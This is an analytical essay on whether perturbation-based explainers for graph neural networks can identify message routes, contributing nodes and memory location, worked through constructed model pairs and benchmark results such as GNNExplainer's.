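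This works for all three of their results. In the edge-perturbation construction, the internal fact is whether a distant node sends any messages, and in the combined construction, it is which node carries the memory from one time step to the next.

A non-zero message does not show that the prediction relied on it, because the receiver may ignore it. A zero message can also affect the receiver, since it adds nothing to a sum of messages but pulls an average toward zero. A stricter test of reliance is whether the output changes when that message alone is overwritten with zero. The result is a definite fact about the model's internals, and the same pair argument applies to it, even though only someone with access to the internals could run the test directly.

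### What "for every explainer" leaves open

All three theorems have the same form: for any bound $K$ and any explainer $g$, there is a model $\Phi$ that has a transparent model, but $g$ cannot determine that transparent model. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because an explainer that always returns the same drawing also fails on some model.

The proofs establish the stronger result that, once $K$ is fixed, there is a single pair of models that no explainer in the class can tell apart, so designing a better explainer within the class would not help. But the pair depends on $K$, so someone who already has the two models and is allowed to raise the features beyond that bound might be able to tell them apart.

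The theorems show that some models have a twin, meaning a model with the same responses but a different interior. They don't show how common such models are, or whether a particular trained model is one of them, which is usually what a user wants to know. Lewbel's survey calls a quantity generically identified if identification fails only in a vanishingly small part of the class. If that were true here, Vu and Thai's pairs would be correct but of little practical interest.

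Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every causal model, passive observation leaves some facts about the effects of interventions undetermined, and experiments leave some counterfactual facts undetermined. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Vu and Thai have no theorem of this strength for graph neural networks. Even a theorem covering almost all possible networks would need a further argument to apply to trained ones, because training doesn't sample evenly from all possible networks.

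In their experiments, the researchers combined separately trained layers into pairs of temporal networks with identical outputs and visibly different memories, for a synthetic task and for traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles. This shows that trained parts can form such a pair, and they take it as evidence that the problem can arise from training. But they assembled the pairs so that the outputs would match, so the experiments can't show how often an explainer would be wrong about an ordinary trained network. An explainer might even do well in practice if most trained networks happened to use the route it assumes by default.

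### Three choices that decide the answer

Whether an internal fact is identifiable also depends on how finely one describes the network's interior. Suppose four nodes form a square, with node 3 opposite node 1, and a two-layer network's prediction at node 1 changes when node 3's feature changes. In two layers, the information can only have come through node 2, node 4 or both. An explainer can therefore establish that the network uses at least one of these routes, even if it can't establish which. Lewbel calls this set identification, meaning that the data exclude some possibilities without singling out one. An accurate explanation would report the remaining possibilities instead of picking one.

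An explanation can also give more detail than the route. He, Mishne and colleagues distinguish explanations that give each input edge one score from those that score the edge separately in each layer. Two models could use the same edges in different layers, and they would then have the same edge-level description but different layer-level ones.

Whether an internal fact can be identified depends just as much on the class of models considered. In the three-node example whose output was $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, the coefficient of $x_2$ could come from two walks or from one walk that doubles the value. If the tester knows that every weight in the network is 1, the coefficient must come from two walks, so the number of walks becomes identifiable. The tester has to get any such restriction from a source other than the responses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that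 a restriction on the permitted explanations is an assumption and should not be reported as a finding.

Vu and Thai's constructions depend on allowing a broad class of models. The constructions give different nodes different internal constants, which switch messages on or off, and Vu and Thai suggest that a zero weight and a bias could produce these constants. But all nodes in a standard graph neural network share the same weights and biases, so a bias would give every node the same constant. The constructions need something that distinguishes the nodes, such as a fixed label on each node that the explainer does not perturb. A tester who knew that the nodes had no labels and all followed one rule could rule out a model in which only one of nodes 2 and 4 of the square ever sends messages, because the two nodes would have to treat equal features equally.

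The remaining choice is which perturbations to allow. Allowing more can help distinguish two models and never makes them harder to distinguish, because it only adds pairs to the response set, and models that agree on the larger set also agree on the smaller one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system in which two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If one only checks that an explanation reproduces the system's normal behaviour, "only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" fit equally well. Both explanations are minimal, and because the units are interchangeable, a preference for simplicity cannot decide between them. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the claim that only $B$ matters. The same test on $B$ refutes the other claim, leaving only the explanation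 that includes both units.

Those tests require access to the model's interior, and in larger networks even that access may leave several possible answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many different circuits that each perfectly reproduce the behaviour of one small network. An explainer restricted to the input can at most combine feature changes with edge deletions. If two models give the same outputs under every such combination, they also do so under feature changes alone and under edge deletions alone, so Vu and Thai's result about memory covers all three classes of explainer. Their other two results, about the route a message takes and the nodes that contribute to a prediction, each need a separate pair of models.

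## Changing node features does not reveal the path a message took

Vu and Thai's first theorem concerns explainers that change node features and leave every edge in place. Changing features can reveal which nodes' values a prediction depends on. But when two routes lead from such a node to the target, the model's responses may fit either route equally well. In the original example, the network has a memory, and the target returns the largest value that a distant node has held so far. An appendix to their 2022 version drops the memory, which makes the argument easier to follow.

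### Two routes around a square

Four nodes form a square, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. A two-layer network must output node 3's value at node 1 and zero everywhere else. Node 3 is two steps from node 1, so its value can arrive only through node 2 or node 4, the two relays.

Each node has a constant $s_j$ that works as a gate. If the node's current value is $h_j$, its message is

$$m_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j - s_j)$$

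where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An open node has $s_j = 0$ and sends its value. A closed node has $s_j = k$, so its message is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j - k)$, which is zero unless its value exceeds $k$. Each node adds up its incoming messages, and the sum replaces its old value. At the end, READOUT subtracts $k$ from the values of nodes 2, 3 and 4 in the same way, which makes their outputs zero.

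In both models, node 3 is open and node 1 is closed. Model A opens node 2 and closes node 4, while model B does the reverse. With $k = 10$ and the features 1, 2, 5 and 3, the values are:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Model A, after layer 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Model A, after layer 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Model A, output | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
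| Model B, after layer 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B, after layer 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Model B, output | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer of both models, node 3 sends its value of 5 to the two relays, nodes 2 and 4, so both relays hold 5. In the second layer, only the open relay passes the 5 on to node 1. The open relay is node 2 in model A and node 4 in model B.

If we raise node 3's feature to 6, both models return 6. If we change node 2's feature from 2 to 9, both still return 5. Node 2's value moves to nodes 1 and 3 in the first layer, and in the second it can only reach nodes 2 and 4. The relays' own features therefore never reach the prediction at node 1, so changing them can't reveal which relay is open.

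Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 distinguishes the models. Model A then returns 0, because its only route is gone, while model B still returns 5. This test is simple, but a node-perturbation explainer doesn't run it.

### One number for two routes

Feature changes fail here because they disturb both routes at the source. He and Mishne write the derivative of a prediction with respect to an input feature as a sum over all walks between them, where each walk contributes the product of the derivatives along its steps. For the square, with $y_1$ as the output at node 1, this gives

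$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_3} = \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial h_2}\,\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_3} + \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial h_4}\,\frac{\partial h_4}{\partial x_3}$$

In model A the two terms are 1 and 0, and in model B they are 0 and 1. A third model could send half the value through each relay. The sum is 1 in every case, and changing $x_3$ lets a tester measure only the sum. Reading the weights wouldn't help either if the explainer used them only to calculate this derivative.

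*Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in a network that predicts researchers' fields. Suppose an explainer reports that author $a_2$ matters to the prediction for author $a_1$. Both have written papers with the same third author and published at the same conference. Masking $a_2$ disturbs both connections, so the drop in the output doesn't show whether the network relied on the shared co-author or the shared conference.

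Vu and Thai conclude that a node-perturbation explainer must treat nodes 2 and 4 of the square alike. If it highlights both, it includes a node that forwarded nothing, and if it highlights neither, it omits the one that forwarded the message. Omitting both is a mistake if the highlighted nodes are read as the message's route. It is correct if they are read as the nodes whose features affect the prediction, since only node 3's feature does.

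### What the bound on feature values does

The theorem covers only features up to a bound $K$, the smaller of the constants that close the gates (both are 10 in the example). Above this bound, a closed gate lets part of the message through. If node 3's feature is 15, the closed relay holds 15 and sends 5.

This leak doesn't help a tester who watches node 1. The relays have the same two neighbours, so after the first layer both hold the same value,

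$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

In the second layer, the open relay sends $v$ and the closed one sends $\mathrm{ReLU}(v - k)$. Node 1 adds the two, so the total is the same whichever relay is open. With $x_3 = 15$ and the other features as before, both models return 20, which is the wrong answer to the original task. The two models give the same output at node 1 for every choice of features. The same is true of the version with memory, because there a node's memory affects only that node's own output.

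The bound does matter at nodes 2 and 4. If we raise node 2's feature to 15 and leave the others unchanged, model A outputs 10 at both nodes and model B outputs 0, so a tester who reads those outputs can tell the models apart. The internal fact in dispute, that only node 2 sends messages to node 1, also depends on the bound, because it is true of model A only while node 4 sends none.

The construction uses the bound in both places because it builds its switch by subtraction. If each message is instead $g_j h_j$, where $g_j$ is 1 for an open node and 0 for a closed one, a closed node sends a message of zero whatever its feature value. With the same kind of switch in READOUT, the outputs of all four nodes agree without any bound. So the limit on feature size is a weakness of this particular construction, and testing with very large features does not get around the theorem in general.

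A more serious condition is that each node must discard its own value when it updates. Many networks keep it, as in the three-node example at the start, where each node adds the incoming messages to its old value. If the nodes in the square do the same, model A returns $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ and model B returns $x_1 + 2x_4 + x_3$, as long as the closed gates stay closed. With the features above, the outputs are 10 and 12. Raising node 2's feature by one now raises model A's output by two and leaves model B's unchanged, so node perturbation distinguishes the two models.

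Even so, a response to $x_2$ shows only that node 2 sends something, not that it forwards what it got from node 3. Suppose two networks both return $x_2 + x_3$ at node 1, and node 1 receives node 2's value directly in both. If node 3's value travels through node 2 in one network and through node 4 in the other, the two networks still respond identically to feature changes. Such a pair can be built by giving each node's state separate slots for its own value and for what it has received.

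### Can the two relays differ at all?

The strongest objection to the construction is that it gives nodes 2 and 4 different gates, although a standard network uses the same weights at every node. Vu and Thai's remark that each node has "a distinct set of neurons" doesn't resolve this, because those neurons would still share their weights. *Accurate and Scalable Graph Neural Networks via Message Invariance* (2025) explains that, as a result, nodes in equivalent positions in a small symmetric graph always have the same state, whatever the architecture. If nodes 2 and 4 had equal features, they would send identical messages, and neither model A nor model B could exist.

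The construction is easy to repair by colouring the nodes. Give every node two extra features, a red mark $r_j$ and a blue mark $b_j$, each 0 or 1. Node 2 is red, node 4 is blue, node 3 has both marks and node 1 has neither. Model A now uses one rule for all nodes,

$$m_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_j - k(1 - r_j)\big)$$

and model B uses the same rule with $b_j$ in place of $r_j$. Red nodes are open in model A and blue nodes in model B, which reproduces the gates of the original pair exactly. READOUT can subtract $k(r_j + b_j)$, so that only node 1, which has no marks, gives a non-zero output. Every node now has the same weights, and both models are ordinary layers with a bias and a ReLU.

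An explainer that changes only the values $x_j$ still can't tell the models apart. One that can also change colours can distinguish them by making both relays red. Model A then receives 5 from each relay and returns 10, while model B has no blue relay left and returns 0. Swapping the two colours wouldn't distinguish the models, because each would use the other's original route and both would still return 5.

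Whether a real explainer finds the route can depend on whether it changes the colour marks. If PGM-Explainer averages the marks along with the other features, node 2 becomes half red and half blue, and its gate in both models becomes 5. That is just enough to stop the 5 from node 3, so model A returns 0 and model B returns 5. The explainer has found the route, but only by using a half-red node, which doesn't occur in the data. If its user had excluded the colour columns as fixed properties of the nodes, it would not have found the route.

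### A pair that survives recolouring

This loophole does not exist in networks with attention, where each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages, using weights computed from the nodes' states. Suppose that in the first layer each node takes the plain average of its neighbours' values and keeps its colour in a separate slot. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 5$, both relays then hold 3. In the second layer, model A gives a red neighbour nine times the weight of a blue one, and model B does the opposite. Both models return 3, since model A computes $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 3$ and model B computes $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 3$.

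Now no change of features can distinguish the two models, even if it includes the colours. The relays always hold the same value because they have the same neighbours, and the weights always add up to 1, so the output doesn't depend on how the weights are split between the relays. The same reasoning applies to the outputs of the other three nodes. Model A still takes nine tenths of its answer from node 2, while model B takes nine tenths from node 4.

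This pair also shows that deleting an edge may not solve the problem. If we delete the edge between nodes 1 and 2, node 4 is the only neighbour left, its weight becomes 1, and both models return 3 again. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge, which makes the network recompute its weights, from blocking the message along the edge, which leaves the weights unchanged. They proved that both give the same result when nodes add up messages with fixed coefficients, as in Vu and Thai's square. With attention, the results can differ. Blocking node 2's message leaves 0.3 in model A and 2.7 in model B, but it requires access to the network's internals.

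A tester without that access can delete the edge between nodes 2 and 3 instead. Node 2 then holds 1 and node 4 holds 3, so model A returns 1.2 and model B returns 2.8. Deleting an edge exposes the route in this example, but only if the tester picks the right edge.

### Where real nodes differ

Whether the repaired construction matters in practice depends on how often nodes in real graphs have a feature like colour, and whether an explainer would leave that feature unchanged. In Li and colleagues' academic graph, every node has a type: author, paper or conference. The routes between two authors pass through different types of node, and a network can handle each type differently. Changing a conference into an author would produce a graph that makes no sense, so an explainer has reason to leave the types unchanged.

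Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that many networks also receive features that identify each node uniquely. For example, molecular models often use the coordinates of atoms, and no two atoms occupy the same point. Other networks receive positional encodings, extra features that describe a node's place in the graph and often differ from node to node.

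Traffic forecasting is the clearest case, because the differences between nodes can be stored in the trained weights. *TopoST* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier forecaster, AGCRN, that learns a list of numbers for each node, called an embedding, and uses it to generate that node's message-passing parameters. *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2023) discusses the wider practice of combining shared message-passing layers with such embeddings. In a model like this, changing the recorded speeds on the roads does not change the embedding that distinguishes one road from another.

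There is also a good reason to build models this way. In more than 20 urban datasets, Wei and colleagues found that nodes in the same small neighbourhood often behave quite differently. On average, 55.2% of the variation in how closely nodes track their neighbours was within these neighbourhoods rather than between them. Their model, TopoST, is designed to work in cities it wasn't trained on, so it generates each node's parameters from the shape of the surrounding graph. A rule that depends only on the graph's shape would give nodes 2 and 4 of the square the same parameters, which would rule out Vu and Thai's pair. But most road networks are less symmetric than a square, so their nodes' parameters can differ.

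None of this establishes that trained forecasters send information along one route when the map suggests another. It removes the objection that they couldn't.

Li and colleagues address this by changing the graph instead of the features. Their method, xPath, blocks one path at a time without access to the network's internals. Suppose node D's information reaches node A by both D→C→B→A and D→C→A. xPath deletes the edge from D to C, which cuts both paths, then restores the shorter one by adding a copy of C that receives D's messages and passes them to A but not to B. Only the longer path remains blocked, so the change in the output measures that path's effect.

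In the square, blocking 3→2→1 this way amounts to deleting the link from node 3 to node 2. The method assumes that the extra nodes have no other effect, but in a network that averages its messages, giving A another neighbour changes the weight of every other message A receives.

### GNNExplainer on a ring of six nodes

Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer to find the "important features and pathways" behind a prediction. Vu and Thai tested whether it could find a route in a ring of six nodes, one of which is active. A two-layer network must pass the activation on to the nodes two steps away. The correct explanation for one of those nodes is the two edges and three nodes that make up the shorter route from the active node.

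They compared GNNExplainer with a naive method that picks the edges to which the prediction is most sensitive. The table gives the share of correct edges and nodes that each method found, and the share of incorrect ones that it included.

| Method | Correct edges | Incorrect edges | Correct nodes | Incorrect nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive edge perturbation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GNNExplainer, nodes only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
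| GNNExplainer, nodes and edges | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

There are two correct edges and four incorrect ones, so the second row means that GNNExplainer returned both correct edges and two incorrect ones. The edge results did not vary between runs, as we would expect if it always highlighted both sides of the ring next to the target. The third row corresponds to one correct and one incorrect edge on average. Two edges picked at random would score 0.33 in both columns, so this is only slightly better than chance. The node scores are also not much better than chance, since three nodes picked at random would score 0.50 and 0.50.

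Vu and Thai present the second row as support for their theorem, but the ring differs from the square in an important way. One side of the ring leads from the active node to the target in two steps and the other in four. A two-layer network can't use the longer side. Someone who knows the number of layers, and has found by changing features that the target depends on the active node, can read the route off the graph. The information was there, and GNNExplainer did not use it. (Without knowing the number of layers, a tester could not exclude a deeper network that went the long way round.)

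The third row supports this point more strongly. An explainer that may change both nodes and edges can ignore the features and run every test that the naive method ran. Since the naive method was perfect, a perfect answer was available to this explainer too. Vu and Thai say that this row also supports their claim, but it can only be evidence about one algorithm, not evidence that information was missing.

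They don't show what went wrong. The fractional mask values that Yuan and colleagues warned about may be part of the problem. The search may also be unstable. When Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer on the same graph, the edge rankings often correlated only weakly between runs, and in a separate pilot they could not confirm that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation. Their networks classified whole graphs, so this is only indirect evidence about the ring, but instability would fit the large variation between runs in the third row.

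The naive method's task was also easy, because the network can use only one route in the ring and every edge on that route is necessary. If both relays of the square forwarded the 5 and node 1 took the larger message, testing one edge at a time would miss both routes.

Other experiments in Vu and Thai's 2022 version suggest that GNNExplainer's results depend heavily on the network being explained. For GCN, a common architecture, perturbing nodes and edges together gave the highest accuracy on all eight synthetic datasets. For GIN, also common, perturbing only the nodes did best on most of them. The comparison is rough because Vu and Thai scored node perturbation on nodes, edge perturbation on edges, and the combination on the average of the two. But missing information can't explain why the combination sometimes did worse than node perturbation alone, since it perturbs the nodes too.

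## Deleting edges does not reveal every node that contributes

In the square with two relays, deleting one edge exposed a route that changing features could not. By Vu and Thai's second theorem, however, an explainer that only deletes edges may be unable to establish whether the network uses a particular node's value at all.

### Two models on a path

The graph is again the path 3–2–1. A two-layer network, the two-source model, outputs at node 1 the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3. In the first layer, node 2 sends its own value to node 1, and node 3 sends its value to node 2. In the second layer, node 2 passes node 3's value on to node 1. Node 1 stores the two values in separate slots and outputs the larger one.

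The one-source model is the same except that node 3's gate is closed, so node 3 sends nothing and node 1 outputs node 2's value. Both models output zero at nodes 2 and 3. The table gives the output at node 1 when $X_2 = 5$, first with $X_3 = 3$ and then with $X_3 = 7$.

| Edges deleted | Two-source, $X_3 = 3$ | One-source, $X_3 = 3$ | Two-source, $X_3 = 7$ | One-source, $X_3 = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
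| None | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $X_3$ is 3, both models give the same output after any edge deletion, so no edge-perturbation explainer can distinguish them. Raising $X_3$ to 7 would distinguish them, but that changes a feature rather than an edge. Vu and Thai state the theorem for fixed features up to the bound $K$, and their proof also requires $X_2$ to be larger than $X_3$. If $X_2$ were 5 and $X_3$ were 7, deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 would lower the two-source model's output and leave the other's unchanged.

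In the original version, node 1 also has a memory and returns the largest value it has received so far. The printed formula for the maximum of three values (the two messages and the memory) exceeds the true maximum by a third of the gap between the two smaller values. For 5, 3 and 0 it gives 6 instead of 5, and the two models as printed would return 6 and 5 on the intact graph. The construction can be fixed by applying the formula for the maximum of two values, $(a + b + |a - b|)/2$, first to the messages and then to the result and the memory, and the theorem still holds.

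When a model has a memory, an old value can also hide a newer one. Suppose node 2 has the value 9 at the first time step and 2 at the second, while node 3 has 3 and then 7. Node 3 has the larger value at the second step, but both models still return 9, node 2's earlier value.

### A simpler pair

The gates in this construction differ from node to node, which was the main objection to the square. On the path, a simpler pair of networks avoids that objection. Every node replaces its value with the largest among its own and its neighbours' values, once in one network and twice in the other. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 start with 1, 5 and 3.

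After one round, node 1 holds 5. After two rounds it still holds 5, because node 3's value of 3 was not the largest that node 2 compared. The two networks give the same outputs at all three nodes, whichever edges the tester deletes. If node 3 starts with 7 instead, node 1 ends with 5 in the first network and 7 in the second. This example works without gates, labels or a limit on the features. Knowing the number of layers wouldn't help the tester tell the networks apart either, since the first network could have a second layer that ignores its messages.

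It also fits the reason Vu and Thai give for their result, that an intermediate node "gates" the path. Node 2 does this in the simpler pair. But in their own two-source model, node 2 forwards the 3 regardless, and node 1 makes the comparison.

### Why no deletion exposes the smaller value

When a stronger contribution masks a weaker one, removing the weaker one does not change the output. To detect the weaker contribution, a tester has to remove the stronger one and leave the weaker one in place. If nodes 2 and 3 were both direct neighbours of node 1, the tester could do this by deleting the edge to node 2, which would lower the two-source model's output to 3 and the one-source model's to 0. This is impossible on the path because node 3's only route to node 1 runs through node 2, so cutting off node 2 also cuts off node 3.

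Weakening edges instead of deleting them doesn't help. Suppose an explainer multiplies the messages on edge 1–2 by $\omega_{12}$ and those on edge 2–3 by $\omega_{23}$, with both weights between 0 and 1, as GNNExplainer does. The two-source model then returns

$$\max(5\,\omega_{12},\; 3\,\omega_{12}\,\omega_{23}) = 5\,\omega_{12}$$

and the one-source model also returns $5\,\omega_{12}$. The outputs agree for all such weights, and so do their gradients with respect to the weights. This pair therefore defeats GNNExplainer too when it masks only edges.

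Changing features can distinguish the models, but only if the change is large enough. In both models, raising $X_3$ from 3 to 4 has no effect, and the derivative of the output with respect to $X_3$ is zero. The tester has to raise $X_3$ above 5 or lower $X_2$ below 3. PGM-Explainer, which substitutes averages, might do neither. If node 1's value is 1, the average of the three values is 3. Replacing node 3's value then changes nothing, and replacing node 2's value makes both models return 3, so PGM-Explainer would not distinguish them.

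### Does node 3 contribute?

Whether an explainer is wrong to leave out node 3 depends on what "contributes" means. With the values 5 and 3, the output stays the same if node 3 is cut off or its value changes slightly, so we can reasonably say that this prediction does not depend on node 3. In that sense, an explainer that highlights only node 2 is right about both models. The theorem still holds, but the explainer misses only how the network would treat other inputs, which an explanation of one prediction may not be meant to show.

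Vu and Thai take the other view. In the two-source model, node 1 receives node 3's value and compares it with node 2's, so their transparent model keeps node 3 even when node 2 has the larger value. The network returned 5 because it was the larger of two numbers, one of which came from node 3. On this reading, an explanation should highlight both nodes for the two-source model but only node 2 for the one-source model.

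Both readings are defensible. Suppose two auctioneers each receive sealed bids of 5 and 3. One opens both envelopes, and the other throws away the bid of 3 unopened. Both sell at 5. A buyer who asks why the price was 5 doesn't need to hear about the lower bid, but an auditor needs to know whether the auctioneer opened it.

The choice matters when people act on an explanation. Suppose a traffic model forecasts the delay on road 1 as the larger of the delays on roads 2 and 3, and an explainer marks road 3 as irrelevant to today's forecast. That is correct, but an engineer who removes the sensor on road 3 as a result will get bad forecasts whenever road 3 has the longer delay.

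The opposite disagreement arises in *WOMBAT* (2026), a molecular benchmark that includes a network with hand-set weights. This network gives a positive answer only when a molecule contains two required substructures. If only one is present, it raises the network's score, but not enough to cross the threshold. Removing that substructure would leave the answer at "no", yet an explainer that credits it has correctly described the score. *WOMBAT* attributes some explainers' lower success rates to such molecules. An explainer that measures effects on the score can therefore lose marks for reporting a real influence if it is graded by effects on the label.

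### When two pieces of evidence are equally good

A related problem affects benchmarks that grade explainers by removing the highlighted part of a graph and checking whether the output changes. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts their example of a network that assigns a class whenever a graph contains either of two motifs, which are small patterns of nodes and edges. If both are present, removing only one doesn't change the class, so the test would rate each motif as unimportant.

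Unlike the masked value on the path, this contribution can be found by deleting edges, but not by removing one motif at a time. If the two motifs share no edges, the tester can delete both, see the answer change, and then confirm that either one alone restores the original answer.

The other common way to grade an explanation is to compare it with a motif that researchers planted in the graph. This can go wrong when the network needs only part of the motif, because a correct explanation then need not include all of it. Faber and colleagues call this pitfall "redundant evidence". It affects the most familiar benchmark, in which the network has to recognise the nodes that belong to a planted "house", a square with a triangle as its roof. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square alone or the triangle alone also leads to the correct prediction in nearly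 all cases. An explainer that returned only the triangle could therefore be right about the network and still lose marks for omitting the rest of the house. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that supports the prediction and grading explanations against that.

A planted motif may even play no part in the prediction. Faber and colleagues point out that a network can predict class 0 by default and detect only class 1's motif. Nobody can then find class 0's motif by explaining the network, because the network doesn't use it. Conversely, an explainer that returns the target's nearest neighbours may score well even though its output reveals nothing about the network.

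To avoid these pitfalls, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* introduces three benchmarks, on infection, communities and negative evidence. None of the explainers that Faber and colleagues tested mastered all three. Even on an infection task, several paths may lead from infected nodes to the target, so He, Mishne and colleagues explained only nodes with a single correct infection path in their experiments. This makes the grading fair, but the scores don't measure how well an explainer handles redundant paths.

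Scoring an explanation with the network itself also avoids having to choose one correct answer. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates a graph to represent a whole class and checks that the network assigns it to that class with a score close to 1. Different random starting points can produce different graphs for the same class, which is appropriate if several patterns lead the network to predict that class. A high score shows that a pattern is sufficient for the network to predict the class, but not that the network used it in any particular prediction.

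Redundancy is a problem even for networks that produce their own explanations. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) traced the inconsistency of such explanations across random training seeds to redundancy in the explanations. This redundancy arises when training puts too little pressure on explanations to be concise, and they found it difficult to eliminate.

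### Comparing the kinds of perturbation

Vu and Thai (2022) compared perturbing nodes, edges or both, and found that the best choice usually differed between GCN and GIN. They used GNNExplainer throughout because it was the only black-box method they knew of that supported all three options.

Four of the eight synthetic datasets, including the one with houses, came from Ying and colleagues. Vu and Thai built the other four. In two of these, every node in a motif takes its label from the node whose random features have the largest sum. In the other two, information has to travel from one fixed position in the motif to another. The score was the share of selected nodes or edges that lay in the planted motif.

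For the GIN architecture, edge perturbation was the worst of the three on six of the eight datasets. For GCN, it beat node perturbation on four datasets: the house dataset, one of the grid datasets, and both datasets where the largest sum decides the label. When Vu and Thai randomly added and removed edges in the data, the ranking for a given task and architecture mostly stayed the same.

These results don't test the second theorem. The two datasets with a largest sum resemble its construction, since one node's value hides the others, but edge perturbation did better than node perturbation there with GCN. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the score increases when an explainer selects edges inside the motif, even if the network didn't use them. The score doesn't measure whether the explainer can distinguish a value that the network compared with a larger one from a value that the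 network ignored.

The three real datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, are networks of scientific papers linked by citations. On these, node perturbation scored highest for both GCN and GAT, an architecture with attention. The correct explanations are unknown, so Vu and Thai held five selected nodes fixed and measured "fidelity". They describe it as the probability that the prediction changes, but they treat a high score as good, which makes sense only if it is the probability that the prediction stays the same. The measure is defined only for nodes, so when they perturbed edges, they gave each node the score of its highest-scoring edge. This conversion may have put edge perturbation at a disadvantage.

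Vu and Thai conclude that the choice of perturbation should depend on the model and the task, but this advice is hard to turn into a rule that users can follow. Chaszczewicz describes a group that tested explainers on ten real datasets and drew up a decision tree for choosing among them. On a new dataset, the best explainer was one the tree did not recommend for any measure or type of explanation. The same group found that on the early synthetic datasets, the specialised explainers almost always did worse than simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by the links between them without running the network.

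## Changing both does not reveal when or in which layer information was combined

An explainer that can both change features and delete edges can tell apart both of the earlier pairs of models, by deleting an edge on one side of the square and by raising node 3's value above node 2's on the path. Vu and Thai's third theorem concerns a limit that remains when the model has a memory. If a prediction depends on a value from an earlier time step, the explainer can find out which node the value came from, but it may be unable to find out which node stored it in the meantime, and therefore when it travelled along the edges.

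### Two places to keep a memory

The graph is again the path 3–2–1, and messages pass through two layers at every time step. Node 1 must output the largest value that node 3 has had so far, and the other nodes must output zero. Vu and Thai describe two models that do this. In the receiver model, node 3 sends its current value through node 2 to node 1, which stores the largest value it has received. In the source model, node 3 stores its own largest value and sends that, and node 1 outputs the value it receives. Suppose node 3 has the value 5 at the first step and 1 at the second.

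| | Node 3 sends | Node 1 receives | Node 1 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver model, step 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Receiver model, step 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Source model, step 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Source model, step 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both models return 5 at the second step, but the 5 crossed the edges at the first step in the receiver model and at the second step in the source model.

The tester may change any value at any step. If node 3's first value is 8 instead of 5, both models return 8, and if its second value is 9, both return 9. These tests show that the model stores information about node 3's past, but not where. Deleting edges doesn't reveal the location either, because each model uses the same graph for the whole sequence. Deleting either edge 1–2 or edge 2–3 stops information from node 3 reaching node 1 at both steps, so both models return 0. The path has two edges, so deletions give four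 possible graphs, and the models agree on all four for every sequence of features up to the bound $K$.

The source model needs two corrections to work as described. Vu and Thai's table of constants contradicts their text by closing node 3's gate and giving the memory to node 1, and a model with those constants always returns 0. Their message formula is meant to pick the larger of a node's current and stored values, using two helper features that hold the difference between them. If those features start at zero, as in the first construction, node 3's first-layer message is instead the average of the two values, or 3 for the values 1 and 5. Computing the difference before the first layer fixes this. The theorem holds for the corrected model.

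### The same result with one rule for all nodes

Vu and Thai's gates again differ from node to node, but a simpler pair of networks doesn't need them. In one round of message passing, let every node replace its value with the largest of its neighbours' values, and write $M$ for this operation. Both networks apply it twice. One network stores the largest result that each node has computed so far. The other stores the largest feature that each node has had so far and applies the two rounds to these stored features. Their outputs are the two sides of

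$$\max_t M\big(M(X^{(t)})\big) = M\big(M(\max_t X^{(t)})\big)$$

The two sides are equal because the largest value is the same whether one searches first over time or among neighbours. The networks therefore give the same output at every node, for features of any size and for any graph that stays the same throughout the sequence. With the values 5 and 1 at node 3 and zeros elsewhere, both return 5 at node 1. The first network keeps that 5 at node 1, like the receiver model, and the second keeps it at node 3, like the source model.

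### Deleting an edge at one time step

Vu and Thai note that their proof depends on edge deletion removing the edge at every time step. They suggest removing it at only some steps. The table shows the output at the second step, and it applies both to the receiver and source models and to the two networks without gates.

| When edge 2–3 is missing | Memory at node 1 | Memory at node 3 |
|---|---|---|
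| Never | 5 | 5 |
| At both steps | 0 | 0 |
| At the second step only | 5 | 0 |
| At the first step only | 1 | 5 |

If the edge is missing only at the second step, node 1 already has the 5 in the receiver model. In the source model, the 5 is still at node 3 and can't reach node 1.

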